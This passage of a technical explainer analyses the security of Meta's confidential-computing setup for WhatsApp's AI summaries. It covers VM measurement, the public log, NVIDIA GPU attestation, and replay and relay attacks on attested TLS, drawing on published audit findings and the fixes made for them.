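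4. If the machine has a GPU, the VM checks the GPU's attestation and shuts down if the check fails.
5. A program called the package loader fetches the application from a folder that the VM shares with the host. It checks the application's hash against a list and against the proofs from the public log.

The application that processes the messages runs in a container, separate from the base system, so Meta can update it without releasing a new base image. But the launch digest does not cover the container. The phone instead gets the container's hash from the attestation agent, a program in the base system that collects the evidence.

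Hess and colleagues reviewed an early proposal for this arrangement and warned that if a malicious container broke out into the base system, it could make the VM report a false hash for the container. They called this a significant change to the threat model. They recommended that the VM refuse any package without a valid proof, which the package loader now does. A malicious container would therefore have to appear in the public log before it could run, giving researchers a chance to find it.

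Such a check helps only if the VM stops when the check fails, and in early 2025 the VM did not stop. Hess and colleagues altered one of the files that the VM was supposed to verify. The verification program reported an error and exited, but the main service started anyway, and the user had no way to notice. Meta corrected the start-up order, and a retest showed that the main service no longer starts after a failed check.

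The host still supplies some files through two channels. The VM closes one before it accepts its first request, but the other stays open for files that need regular updates, such as lists of revoked software. Meta says the VM validates every file before copying it into memory. This follows Trail of Bits' advice to measure each input or treat it as hostile.

Validation is harder to get right than measurement, because a validation routine catches only what its programmer anticipated, while including a file in the digest makes any change to it visible. The description of these routines also comes from Meta, and both audits ended more than a year before Meta published the latest version.

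### An image that outsiders cannot rebuild

Even a complete measurement is useful only if somebody has examined the software in the image. This is much easier if the image is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code with the same tools gets an identical file. A researcher can then read the source and compare hashes to confirm that the image was built from it. Otherwise, as with Google's firmware, the researcher has to analyse the compiled programs and can miss small changes.

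Hess and colleagues found that outsiders could not rebuild WhatsApp's VM images. The images combined public Linux packages with programs that Meta had compiled itself. A developer had compiled the firmware by hand and stored it in an internal location for the deployment system to fetch. The auditors rated this finding, TOB-WAPI-18, high because changing one instruction in one program could add a back door.

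They gave an example of a firmware change that would defeat the table of hashes. The firmware is supposed to compare all 32 bytes of each hash, but an engineer could change it to compare only the first 4 and include the altered firmware in a routine update. The new launch digest would go into the public log like any other, and the firmware would behave normally with genuine files.

The engineer can now look for a malicious initial file system whose hash starts with the right 4 bytes. Four bytes have

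$$2^{32} \approx 4.3 \text{ billion}$$

possible values. Trying variants at ten million a second, a computer would need about seven minutes on average. Matching all 32 bytes would take about $2^{256}$ attempts, which no computer could ever make. The altered firmware would accept the malicious file system, and the launch digest would still match the one in the log.

Meta promises only that someone is likely to discover malicious code in an image eventually, not that an image will never contain any. Hess and colleagues concluded that the original build process did not meet even this standard, because a single engineer could have added code that Meta's own security staff would probably never find.

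Meta then set up automatic builds that record where each component came from. It now compiles every program in the image from tracked source code or checks it against a tracked list of hashes. It also moved the VM that runs the language model to vLLM, an open-source program for serving such models. These changes make it harder for one employee to deceive the rest of the company, but they do not let outsiders confirm what the company has built. Hess and colleagues therefore marked the finding as partially resolved.

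In its October 2026 white paper, Meta promises to release the VM images to "eligible researchers", who can inspect them and run them under near-production conditions. Researchers can learn a lot by running an image, but they could easily miss a back door that is activated only by a rare trigger.

### What the public log can reveal

Each VM sends the WhatsApp app a proof that the VM's launch digest is in a public log. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log and signs the proofs. The app checks the signature and refuses to connect to a VM without a valid proof. The app has no built-in list of acceptable digests because Meta releases new images too often.

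Cloudflare does not inspect the software, so its signature shows only that Meta submitted a certain hash at a certain time. To run an image that copied users' messages, Meta would have to record the image's hash in the log, and a researcher who later examined the image might find the code. The log improves security mainly by creating this risk of discovery.

Researchers cannot use the log to detect anything that happens outside the measured image. With the environment-variable flaw, a host could have started the exact image in the log and then added its own code. A researcher could have read all the source code and rebuilt the image perfectly without finding the attack.

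Hess and colleagues also found that the app did not check which log a proof came from. Cloudflare keeps separate logs for Meta's production and test software, and nobody monitored the test logs. A Meta engineer could have entered a malicious image in a test log and used the resulting proof to get users' phones to accept the image. Trail of Bits rated this flaw, TOB-WAPI-20, as high severity, and Meta fixed it by giving the app a list of trusted logs.

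Proofs also never expired, so Meta could have kept using an old image after researchers found a security flaw in it. When Bakos Lang and colleagues retested on 10 April 2025, proofs were valid for 90 days. Later that month, Hess and colleagues found a limit of three weeks for VM images. Meta can also revoke an image before it expires. As of October 2026, it published a new revocation list every three hours, and each list was valid for 24 hours.

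Some of the logged files stay private, including the language models and the standing instructions that Meta gives them. Outsiders see only their hashes. This secrecy was especially risky in early 2025 because Meta stored the models in Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens the file. A model file could therefore have contained code that the public was not allowed to inspect. Meta has since switched to a format that holds only data.

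The hashes of private files have another weakness. For a folder with two files, $f_1$ and $f_2$, the log records

$$H(H(f_1) \,\|\, H(f_2))$$

which covers the contents but not the names. Suppose a reviewer approves a folder with a model and a second file that the VM never uses. An insider could later rename the files, keeping them in the same alphabetical order, so that the VM loaded the unused file as its model. The hash would be the same.

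The Trail of Bits report lists this problem as resolved in its summary but as unresolved in its detailed list of fixes. Meta's reply in the same report supports the detailed list, because Meta was still considering "longer-term mitigations". The private files can no longer run code, so an attacker would gain less from renaming them than before.

Using the log requires trusting Cloudflare. The log's numbered entries, called epochs, each have their own signature, but nothing connects one epoch to the next. Cloudflare could show two researchers different hashes for epoch 500, and they would discover this only if they compared that epoch.

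Hess and colleagues recommended including the previous log digest in each new one:

$$D_{x+1} = H(D_x \,\|\, T_{x+1})$$

where $T_{x+1}$ is the new entry. Two researchers with the same latest digest would then know that they had the same complete history. Other transparency systems go further with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets anyone confirm a single entry without downloading the whole log.

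Bakos Lang and colleagues objected that Meta's documents used the term "inclusion proof", which normally implies a Merkle tree. Meta's October 2026 white paper still uses the term and calls the log "append-only", though a footnote describes it as "a simple log maintained by a third party" and not based on a Merkle tree. Readers who know the usual meaning could therefore overestimate how hard it would be to rewrite the log.

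Users can turn on a WhatsApp report, off by default, that records the attestation report, Cloudflare's signature and the epoch number for the VMs that processed a request. If enough people saved these reports, researchers could compare them with the log and might notice a VM that had served only certain users. Somebody would still have to obtain the VM's image and analyse it.

A VM image could process messages and expire before any outside researcher sees it. If an image contains a security fix that a supplier has asked Meta to keep secret, Meta withholds the image until the secrecy period ends, typically within 90 days, but images expire within weeks. Hess and colleagues recommended that in such cases Meta pay an independent reviewer to examine the changes and publish the result.

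## WhatsApp's servers and the GPU they did not check

The launch digest and the public log cover the software in WhatsApp's VMs, but that software has to send users' messages over a PCIe link to an H100 to have them summarized. In the audit that uncovered the unmeasured boot inputs, Hess and colleagues also found that in February 2025 the VMs neither requested nor verified attestation reports from their GPUs, so the software sent messages without checking what device was receiving them. The audit report lists the problem as TOB-WAPI-28, with high severity and medium difficulty.

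The intended design included the check. The audit's overview, which draws on Meta's design documents, describes the GPU VMs gathering reports and the Orchestrator verifying them. Someone who had read only the documents would have assumed the servers performed the check.

### Why switching on confidential mode was not enough

The VMs did run nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool for managing GPUs, to enable confidential mode. Only the host can store the mode, so the command inside the VM was probably the one that sets the GPU to "ready". If so, the VMs were marking their GPUs as ready for work without first checking any evidence about them.

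Even a correct mode setting doesn't show that the device is a real H100. The VM reads the mode from the device through the driver, and any device can return "on". To rule out an imitation, the VM needs a response that only a real H100 can produce, such as a signature that depends on the private key in its fuses.

In the auditors' scenario, a Meta engineer creates a PCIe device that imitates an H100 in confidential mode and assigns it to the VM. The driver opens an encrypted session with the device, which decrypts the messages, records them and passes them to a real GPU running in ordinary mode. The device then encrypts the real GPU's output and returns it to the VM. Users get correct summaries, and the VM's launch digest still matches the public log.

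Encrypting the PCIe traffic doesn't help here, because the impostor is one of the two parties that hold the keys. The engineer could read every message that reached that VM.

Hess and colleagues don't describe trying to build such a device. It would have to imitate an H100 well enough for NVIDIA's driver to start, although the real GPU behind it could handle much of the imitation. The scenario also assumes that the driver would open a session without checking for itself that the device's certificate came from NVIDIA, which the auditors don't report testing. On their scale, medium difficulty means that an attacker has to write an exploit or know the system in depth.

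Red Hat (2026) lists four conditions for bringing a GPU inside a confidential VM's trust boundary. The GPU must support confidential computing, run in confidential mode, and have a secure link to the VM, and the VM must attest it before use. The first three were certain only if the GPU was genuine, and WhatsApp's servers had skipped the attestation that would have verified this.

### How a verifier checks a GPU

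The check starts with a chain of five certificates, which Gu and colleagues extracted by intercepting NVIDIA's verification software and driver. NVIDIA's root key is at the top, followed by certificates for the GPU model and for the provisioner, the authority that certifies individual chips. The provisioner's key signs the GPU's device identity certificate. The matching private key, in the GPU's fuses, signs the attestation certificate, which contains the public key for checking the GPU's reports.

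The GPU supplies the last two certificates, and the driver supplies the other three. A tampered driver could therefore supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. NVIDIA's verifier prevents this by discarding the root certificate it receives and using its own copy.

The verifier then checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. It uses NVIDIA's OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol) service, a standard type of service that returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Without this step, an attacker who had extracted one GPU's key could keep using that key after NVIDIA found out.

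A host that carries the VM's network traffic could save a "good" answer and replay it after NVIDIA had revoked the certificate. A random number in the request prevents this if the verifier checks that the answer contains the same number. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the service lists the number as optional and omits it from the sample command. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of the results its verification tools return, includes an entry for whether the number matched.

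Once the certificates have passed, the verifier sends the GPU another random number as a challenge. As *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, the GPU puts this number in its report and signs the report with its attestation key. An impostor can copy a real GPU's certificates, because they are not secret, and it can save old reports. But suppose it had saved a trillion reports and the verifier used a 128-bit number. The chance that one of the saved reports contained the right number would be

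$$\frac{10^{12}}{2^{128}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-27}$$

The report holds 64 measurement records, each with the type of measurement, its size and the hash of a component or setting. A separate block lists the driver and firmware versions. The verifier checks the report's signature and random number. It also confirms that the firmware identity in the attestation certificate matches the report, because the GPU derives its signing key partly from its firmware.

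The version numbers tell the verifier which two reference manifests to fetch. One is for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card, and the other is for the driver. Each manifest has its own certificate chain and signature, which the verifier checks against another local root certificate. It then combines the manifests into a list of allowed values. If $m_i$ is the hash in record $i$ and $R_i$ is the set of values that the manifests allow for it, the GPU passes when

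$$m_i \in R_i \quad \text{for every active record } i$$

NVIDIA's tools also confirm that the two manifests don't both contain an active value for the same record. The term "active" suggests that the manifests don't cover all 64 records, so a match may leave some of them unchecked.

Once the GPU has passed, the customer's software can set it to "ready" and send it the model and the messages.

The table shows which part of the check should catch each kind of unsuitable device. The entries follow from the steps above.

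| What the host gives the VM | What should catch it |
|---|---|
| An imitation with copied certificates | The report's signature |
| An imitation that returns an old report | The random number |
| A real GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked | The revocation query |
| A real GPU in the wrong mode | The comparison with the manifests |
| A real GPU with old signed firmware | A rule on permitted versions, or revocation of the old manifest |
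| An imitation that forwards the challenge to a real GPU | A link between the report and the encrypted session |

### What the GPU's report leaves out

A GPU's attestation report shows only that the GPU is genuine and that its firmware and settings match NVIDIA's reference values, although NVIDIA advertises its attestation services with the phrase "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure".

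It doesn't even cover the driver, despite the manifest's name. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum from early 2025, a developer reported that the GPU still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. A reply explained that the driver loads firmware it carries onto the GPU at start-up. The GPU measures that firmware, the VBIOS and the fuses, but not the driver itself. The developer concluded that the CPU's evidence would have to cover the driver.

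The report also doesn't identify the program that the GPU runs. In *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, another forum user asked whether attestation could identify the process, container or model running at a given moment. None of the 31 detailed results in the latest version of NVIDIA's list identifies any of these. The VM sends programs and weights to the GPU after the GPU has started, so a GPU with a perfect report could be running a program that summarizes messages or one that copies them somewhere else.

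WhatsApp has to rely on the CPU's evidence and the public log to fill these gaps. The next table combines information from the forum reply and Meta's October 2026 white paper.

| Component | In the GPU's report? | What covers it on WhatsApp's servers |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS, fuses and firmware from the driver | Yes | The GPU check |
| GPU driver | No | The launch digest, through the hashes of the VM's files |
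| Model weights | No | A hash in the public log |
| Compiled GPU programs | No | The VM's software, plus a log entry for saved programs |
| Messages and summaries | No | Encryption only |

The entry for saved programs is inferred from a category in Meta's log called "LLM runtime kernel cache". In GPU programming, a kernel is a program that runs on the GPU. The VM checks the log's proof before loading this cache.

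### Tying the evidence to one confidential VM

The last row of the table of unsuitable devices describes a harder attack, in which the impostor forwards the VM's random number to a real H100 in confidential mode on another server. The real GPU signs a new and accurate report, which the impostor passes back to the VM. The certificates, random number and measurements are all correct, but the VM is about to send its messages to the impostor.

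The SPDM session can prevent this. A device with a certificate also signs its part of the key exchange. An impostor that substitutes its own part can't produce the real GPU's signature, and one that passes the real GPU's part through unchanged doesn't learn the keys. The VM is therefore safe from this attack if it confirms that the session and the report belong to the same GPU. NVIDIA's list of results has no entry for that check, so the customer has to rely on the driver to enforce it.

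A remote user has a further problem, because the GPU sends its evidence to the VM and not to the user. According to Intel, the trust model relies on the protected CPU environment to establish trust in the GPU. One way to extend that trust to the user is to include the GPU's evidence in the CPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that rents out machines owned by strangers. Each machine attests its GPUs, then puts the result, along with details about the machine, in the user-data field of its TDX quote.

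That field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice the VM would have to put a hash there. A simple version is

$$d = H(K \,\|\, n \,\|\, G)$$

where $K$ is the VM's public key, $n$ is the user's random number and $G$ is the GPU's report. The CPU signs $d$ along with the VM's measurements. Anyone who later swaps in a different GPU report changes the hash, and the user can detect the mismatch.

*C8s* (2026), a design for running containers on clusters of confidential VMs, similarly includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report that a separate service checks. Kostal's draft internet standard, published through the IETF, also requires proof that the CPU, VM and GPUs are cryptographically bound before anyone releases secrets to them.

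However, the CPU will sign any value that the VM's software puts in the field. The signature on $d$ shows that the VM had the report, but not that the GPU described in the report is attached to the VM. A malicious VM could use a report from a GPU elsewhere. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that the TEE.fail attack exploits this weakness. Relying on the binding therefore requires trusting both the VM's software and the CPU's evidence about that software.

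### If the driver or the verifier is compromised

Gu and colleagues warn that any compromise of the confidential VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection, because the VM handles the data first and controls the GPU.

A malicious driver could expose messages without interfering with attestation. It could open a proper session with a genuine H100, pass along every certificate and report unchanged, and send the session keys to the host, which could then decrypt the messages in the staging buffer. The verifier's local root certificate stops a driver from faking a GPU, but it doesn't stop a driver from leaking the keys for a session with a genuine one.

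A compromised verifier could return "passed" for any device, including the auditors' impostor. The environment-variable flaw in WhatsApp's VMs, for example, let a host run its own code with full privileges, and that code could have disabled a GPU check or replaced its result. Meta therefore also had to fix the boot inputs for GPU attestation to protect against a hostile host.

Moving the comparison to another machine protects it from tampering inside the VM, but the VM still collects the evidence and uses the GPU. Even if the verifier works correctly, a malicious VM can send it a valid report and then send the messages to a different device.

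### NVIDIA's part in the check

Customers can send the evidence to NVIDIA's online verifier, which returns a result, or run the comparison themselves. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes the second method, which still uses NVIDIA's manifest and revocation services. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an on-premises system that stores copies of the manifest and revocation data and can serve networks with no internet connection. The system is available to customers who reach an agreement with the company.

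In all three cases NVIDIA decides which firmware is acceptable. In NCC Group's audit of WhatsApp, Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA's verification software ultimately relies on the company's own cloud systems as the trusted verifier, although local caching could make calls to them infrequent. They also described the details of NVIDIA's attestation as "not publicly documented" and NVIDIA's role as less well documented than AMD's.

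The first remark is a little too broad, since with the local option NVIDIA supplies only the reference data and certificate status. The second is partly out of date. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its verification tools, and Gu and colleagues have since described the steps in detail. But the developer who asked about driver measurements had read that source code and still couldn't work out what the measurements covered. The developer also asked whether outsiders could reproduce them without querying a GPU, and the reply didn't include an answer. A customer can confirm that a GPU matches NVIDIA's list but has no documented way to derive the list independently.

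Bakos Lang and colleagues were also concerned about revocation. They considered it the primary defence if someone found a flaw in the GPU's protections, but noted that the revocation processes were "not currently online". They don't specify whether this refers to NVIDIA's service or to Meta's use of it. The fix review by Hess and colleagues lists revocation checking among Meta's plans, which suggests they meant Meta's use.

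### Meta's fix

Hess and colleagues had recommended that Meta use nvtrust, NVIDIA's collection of attestation tools, and build the expected manifests and required NVIDIA certificates into the Orchestrator. They also advised using the time from the user's phone to check whether revocation answers had expired, because a hostile host could set the VM's clock back to make an expired answer look current. For the longer term, they suggested a public log of NVIDIA's manifests and certificates, which would make it easier to notice if NVIDIA issued a special manifest for one customer.

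Meta put the check in the GPU VMs instead. Before starting the main service, each VM now used nvtrust to check the reports from its GPUs and from any switches connecting them. Meta built the manifests into the VM image, so the launch digest covered them.

Hess and colleagues marked the finding as resolved. This was reasonable for the attack they had described, because an impostor without NVIDIA's keys should fail the new check. But the VM still didn't check whether NVIDIA had revoked a GPU's certificate, so a device using a key stolen from a real H100 might have passed. The auditors recommended another review of GPU attestation once Meta had fully implemented it.

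### The GPU check in October 2026

Meta's white paper describes a different source for the reference values. Meta fetches them from NVIDIA in advance, and the host passes them to the VM during boot. The VM retrieves the GPU's signed report, validates it and compares it with these values. If any check fails, the VM shuts down.

The host, which the threat model treats as hostile, therefore delivers the values that define a good GPU. This is safe if the VM verifies NVIDIA's signature on the manifests, as NVIDIA's own tools do, because the host can't change a signed file without invalidating the signature. The white paper's description of the GPU check doesn't mention that signature. If the VM doesn't verify it, the host could supply values that match a GPU in a weaker mode.

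Even with signed manifests, a host could try to run old GPU firmware and present the genuine manifest for that version. Meta blocks this by hardcoding the permitted VBIOS versions in the VM. It does the same for NVSwitch, the chip that connects several GPUs over links that the H100 leaves unencrypted. The remaining firmware comes from the driver in the VM's image, so the host can't choose an older version without changing the launch digest.

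Meta says the check ensures that the GPU's "cryptographic material can still be trusted", which implies a revocation check, but the steps it lists don't include one. Meta has at least dealt with the clock problem. The VM now gets an authenticated time from the network at boot and then relies on a counter in the AMD processor that the hypervisor can't influence.

The result of the GPU check stays inside the VM. When the Orchestrator connects to a GPU VM, it receives AMD's signed report and the proofs from the public log. If the VM is running, the GPU should have passed, because the logged image is supposed to shut down if the check fails. The phone has even less direct evidence, since it checks only the Orchestrator and relies on it to check the other VMs.

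Meta's list of the keys and settings built into the WhatsApp app includes AMD's root key but nothing from NVIDIA. The optional report that users can save contains AMD's certificates but no GPU evidence, so it can't show which GPU processed a message or which firmware that GPU was running. To find out whether the VM rejects an impostor GPU, a researcher would have to obtain the VM image and test the code that performs the check.

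## Genuine evidence from the wrong machine: replay and diversion

The WhatsApp app checks only the Orchestrator directly, so an attacker who takes the Orchestrator's place receives the messages before they reach a GPU, and the H100's protections no longer matter. The attacker can do this without forging anything, because genuine evidence can be enough if it is old or comes from a machine other than the one the user expects.

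### A report with no expiry date

The app connects to the Orchestrator through attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. In ordinary TLS, the server presents a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms the server's name and public key. The Orchestrator instead makes its own certificate and adds an attestation report. In early 2025, the VM put a hash of its public key in a report field whose contents it chooses. AMD's signature on the report therefore showed that the key came from a VM with the right launch digest. The server must also sign part of the handshake (the opening messages of the connection) with the matching private key, so an attacker cannot use a copied certificate without that key.

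The report contained nothing from the phone, however, so it could be reused for any number of connections. Hess and colleagues list this as TOB-WAPI-7 and rate its severity and difficulty high. An attacker who extracted the private key from a genuine VM once could impersonate the service from then on, using an ordinary computer.

In this scenario, the attackers are Meta engineers who can change network settings but can't touch the production servers. They buy an AMD processor, start the genuine Orchestrator image on it and extract its private key with a malicious memory device. They then place a program inside Meta's network, between the gateway where requests arrive and the production servers. The program presents the stolen certificate to each phone, records the messages and passes them on to the real service, so users still get correct summaries.

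The missing freshness matters because physical attacks are often noisy and unreliable, and some timing attacks on processors need millions of signatures. An attacker may succeed once in a laboratory but not on a busy production server. As Trail of Bits explains, stealing the keys of one TLS session normally exposes only that session. Without freshness, one successful attack created a permanent back door.

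Meta fixed the problem by adding a nonce, a random number used once. Every TLS client already sends one in its first message. The Orchestrator now includes the phone's nonce in its attestation report, and the app rejects a report with a different nonce.

### Patch levels from the firmware's own report

A fresh report can still come from a processor with outdated firmware. Each AMD signing key is specific to a chip and a patch level, and firmware can derive keys for patch levels below its own but not above it. AMD's certificate for each key includes the patch level.

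The verifier can therefore read the patch level from the report, where the firmware writes it, or from the certificate, where AMD writes it. In February 2025 the WhatsApp app read only the copy in the report, so an attacker who had taken over old firmware could write the latest patch level there and the app would accept it. Hess and colleagues rated this finding, TOB-WAPI-8, high as well.

The app now compares the patch level in the report with the one in the certificate and enforces a minimum level. If compromised firmware reports a higher level than it has, the two no longer match. If it reports its true level, the app can reject it as outdated.

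### Whose processor signed the report

The app also accepted reports from any AMD processor with the right features, whoever owned it. Signing keys that researchers had extracted from some processors were freely available online, and AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. A Meta engineer could have used one of these keys to sign a report for a server that had no protection. This finding, TOB-WAPI-10, has high severity and only medium difficulty.

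The auditors recommended that Meta either run its own certificate authority for approved servers or build a list of approved chips into the app. They stressed that the app should read the chip's identity from AMD's certificate, not from the report. As with patch levels, the reason is presumably that compromised firmware could write another chip's identity into the report.

AMD offers an alternative signing key, which a cloud company can load onto its own processors. Such a key could identify Meta as the owner, but the auditors advised against it because an insider could extract the shared key from a single compromised processor that never appeared in any public log.

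Meta's fix was partial. Meta now records a server's hardware identity when the server first joins the system, which lets it notice later changes but not rule out earlier tampering with the processor. It also publishes a hash of each processor's certificate in a Cloudflare log. Outsiders can search the log for chips whose keys are known to have leaked, but can't tell from a hash whether a server is in a locked Meta building. Meta considered this sufficient and said future designs would let others verify its hosts cryptographically.

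### One connection, attacked twice

Suppose that on Friday a phone asks for a summary of a group chat, and the report's chosen field holds a hash of the server's public key and the phone's nonce. We use the toy hash from the introduction, which multiplies the key by 31, adds the nonce, and keeps the remainder after division by 997.

In the replay, the attacker extracted a private key from a genuine VM on Monday. The matching public key was 58 and the nonce in that connection was 40, so the signed report contains 841. On Friday the phone sends the nonce 73. The attacker's computer answers with the old certificate and report, but the phone computes 874 from the public key and the new nonce. This doesn't match the 841 in the report, so the phone refuses to connect.

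In the diversion, the attacker runs the genuine Orchestrator image on a second AMD machine and redirects the phone's connection to that machine. It receives the nonce 73, creates a new key, 12, and requests a report from its own processor.

| | Replay | Diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Server's public key | 58 | 12 |
| Value in the signed report | 841 | 445 |
| Value the phone calculates | 874 | 445 |
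| AMD's signature | Valid | Valid |
| Launch digest | Correct | Correct |
| Result | Phone refuses | Phone connects |

Without the nonce, the phone would have compared only the key, and both the replay and the diversion would have worked. The nonce can't stop the diversion because the report is new. The report describes the wrong machine, but the phone has checked nothing that would distinguish that machine from the right one.

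A diversion alone doesn't expose the messages. If the second machine is sound, the genuine software still protects them. The attacker gains something only by breaking that machine's protection, which is easier with a machine at home than with one in a guarded data centre.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces the weakness to protocols that send evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. The client learns what software the server runs, but no longer verifies which server it is. One compromised machine anywhere could then endanger every connection that relies on the same software. Sardar (2025) had earlier distinguished diversion to another data centre from diversion within the same one, listing both for Intel's version of attested TLS. An ordinary certificate should help most against diversion to another data centre. It helps less if the operator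 is the attacker, because the operator can obtain certificates in its own name for any machine.

### Relaying fresh evidence

Another attack, the relay, uses fresh evidence from the correct server and requires no stolen key. The attacker accepts the phone's connection, then connects to the real Orchestrator and sends it the phone's nonce. The Orchestrator returns a new report containing that nonce. If the report covers nothing else, the attacker can attach it to its own certificate, and the phone will accept it.

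Including the server's public key in the report makes the relay harder. The attacker can still obtain the report but must use it with that key, so they need the matching private key to sign the handshake.

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested how well different designs resist relays. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. In such a model, the attacker can read, block, change or insert any network message but can't break the encryption. They also considered the case where the server's private TLS key leaks. They assumed that the designers had already prevented diversion, so preventing it would not stop the attacks they found.

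They tested seven ways to tie evidence to a connection. The table combines their list with the later one in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | What the evidence covers | Named example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | Meta's service, as of July 2026 |
| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | None |
| 3 | The early exporter | None |
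| 4 | The server's public key | None |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | None |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft |

The early exporter is a value that both sides calculate from the client's first message, before they have agreed on a shared secret.

A secure method should guarantee that both ends of a connection hold the same secret. If a client accepts evidence $e$ on a connection with secret $x$, and the server produced that evidence on a connection with secret $y$, then the two secrets must be equal:

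$$\text{Client}(e, x) \land \text{Server}(e, y) \Rightarrow x = y$$

In a relay, the attacker shares one secret with the phone and another with the server, so the two secrets differ. The team tested this rule at three levels. The first uses the Diffie-Hellman secret, the second the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and the third the key that encrypts the client's data. A method that passes at one level also passes at the levels below.

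The third level matters most because that key protects the prompt. None of the seven methods reached it, partly because of the order of the messages. The server sends its evidence during the handshake, before the data key exists, and so the evidence can't include that key. The data key depends on the handshake up to the server's final message.

### What the attacker must already control

All these attacks require the ability to intercept or redirect the connection. A hostile host usually has it, because it carries the VM's network traffic. The other requirements vary considerably.

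| Attack | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Replay of a report without a nonce | A private key extracted from a genuine VM once |
| Relay of a report that covers only a nonce | A connection to the genuine server |
| Relay of a report that covers a nonce and the public key | The private key for the same connection |
| Diversion | A machine that runs the genuine image and whose protection the attacker has broken |

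It therefore matters which method Meta uses, and the sources conflict. Hess and colleagues had recommended adding the phone's nonce to the hash that already covered the public key. If Meta did that, relaying the evidence would require the private key. The July slides place Meta's service under method 1, which has no public key, so a relay would require no stolen secret. By September, Sardar and colleagues had put Meta's updated specification under method 6.

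In slides from March 2026, Sardar (2026) also disagrees with Trail of Bits about freshness, saying that Meta's evidence lacks it. The auditors had accepted the nonce as a fix ten months earlier. The nonce is a random number that the phone chooses for each connection, so it should be enough for the phone to reject an old report. It seems to stop the replay in the auditors' scenario, even if it is weak against relays.

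Method 6 makes the attacker's task much harder. Cocos AI, a system for running confidential AI workloads, creates a new key pair for every connection, so the attacker would have to extract the private key while the client waits for the handshake to finish. *TLS and TEEs* (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina), the response from Cocos AI's makers, argues that their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the VM, but accepts that a good design shouldn't depend entirely on that assumption.

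Someone else can learn the key without attacking the processor. Some services create the key elsewhere and deliver it to the VM, which gives another party a copy. A faulty random number generator can also make the key predictable. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poorly randomised values while reporting success. They don't claim that this exposed any particular service. A valid attestation report wouldn't reveal the problem, because the processor signs whatever key hash the VM supplies.

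CENSUS's arrangement on Google Cloud also combined a nonce with the server's certificate, so it presumably depends on the same assumption.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the makers' replies

Sardar's team first reported the problem to a vendor on 7 October 2025, and it was listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2026-33697 on 26 March 2026. The entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, names only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel processors. Press coverage gave the impression that it applied to attested TLS in general. For example, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) mentioned it alongside WhatsApp and Contrast.

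OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The score assumes that the attacker has local access and that the attack is highly complex, but would seriously harm secrecy and integrity if it succeeded. Sardar and colleagues compare this with lower scores for attacks on processors and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is doubtful, because some attacks on processors have no score and could supply the private key that the relay needs.

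By September 2026 they counted 14 published entries for this family of designs. There are fewer separate flaws than that, since the first three entries describe the same flaw in Cocos AI. Two later Cocos AI entries, each scored 9.1, describe flaws that are simpler and probably more dangerous. In one, the client could accept an AMD report whose chosen field was empty or missing. Such a report isn't tied to any connection, so an attacker could use it without extracting the key.

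The makers responded in different ways:

- Cocos AI's makers acknowledged the relay and planned to tie the evidence to the handshake more closely. They also said they would explore attestation after the handshake.
- Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, a system for running containers in confidential VMs, published a warning on 29 July that its attestation was open to relays.
- The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had its test implementation declared vulnerable on 17 July and archived it five days later.
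- Privasys, which makes software for protected servers, abandoned attestation during the handshake in September and moved it to a later step.

The published timeline includes no acknowledgement from Meta. As of September 2026, Sardar and colleagues considered Contrast and Meta's service still vulnerable.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the findings but objects to headlines that called the technology broken. It argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential computing software and so has a commercial interest in this view, but the list of requirements supports it. When the evidence includes the public key, the relay works only after something else has exposed the private key.

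### Tying evidence to the connection

One remedy is to include the shared secret, or a value derived from it, in the server's evidence. Suppose the phone, the attacker and the server choose the secret numbers $a$, $z$ and $b$. The phone and the attacker then share $g^{az}$, while the attacker and the server share $g^{zb}$. If the server's evidence covers a value derived from $g^{zb}$, it won't match the value the phone derives from $g^{az}$, and the phone will reject the evidence, even if the attacker has the server's private signing key.

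Sardar's team proposed adding such a value to the message in which the server signs the handshake. Miladinovic and colleagues report that this would reach the second level.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting the server's half of the key exchange. Its system, TLSLatch, proves that this half originated inside the protected VM and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. This stops a relay the same way a signed key exchange stops an impostor GPU. Existing applications and TLS software need no changes.

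Another option is to attest after the handshake is complete. The evidence can then cover a value derived from the completed connection, which should make the third level possible. Trail of Bits now recommends a design of this kind, although its auditors had accepted Meta's simpler nonce as a fix. The drawback is that the encrypted connection opens before the client has verified what is at the other end, so the client's software must hold back the prompt until then.

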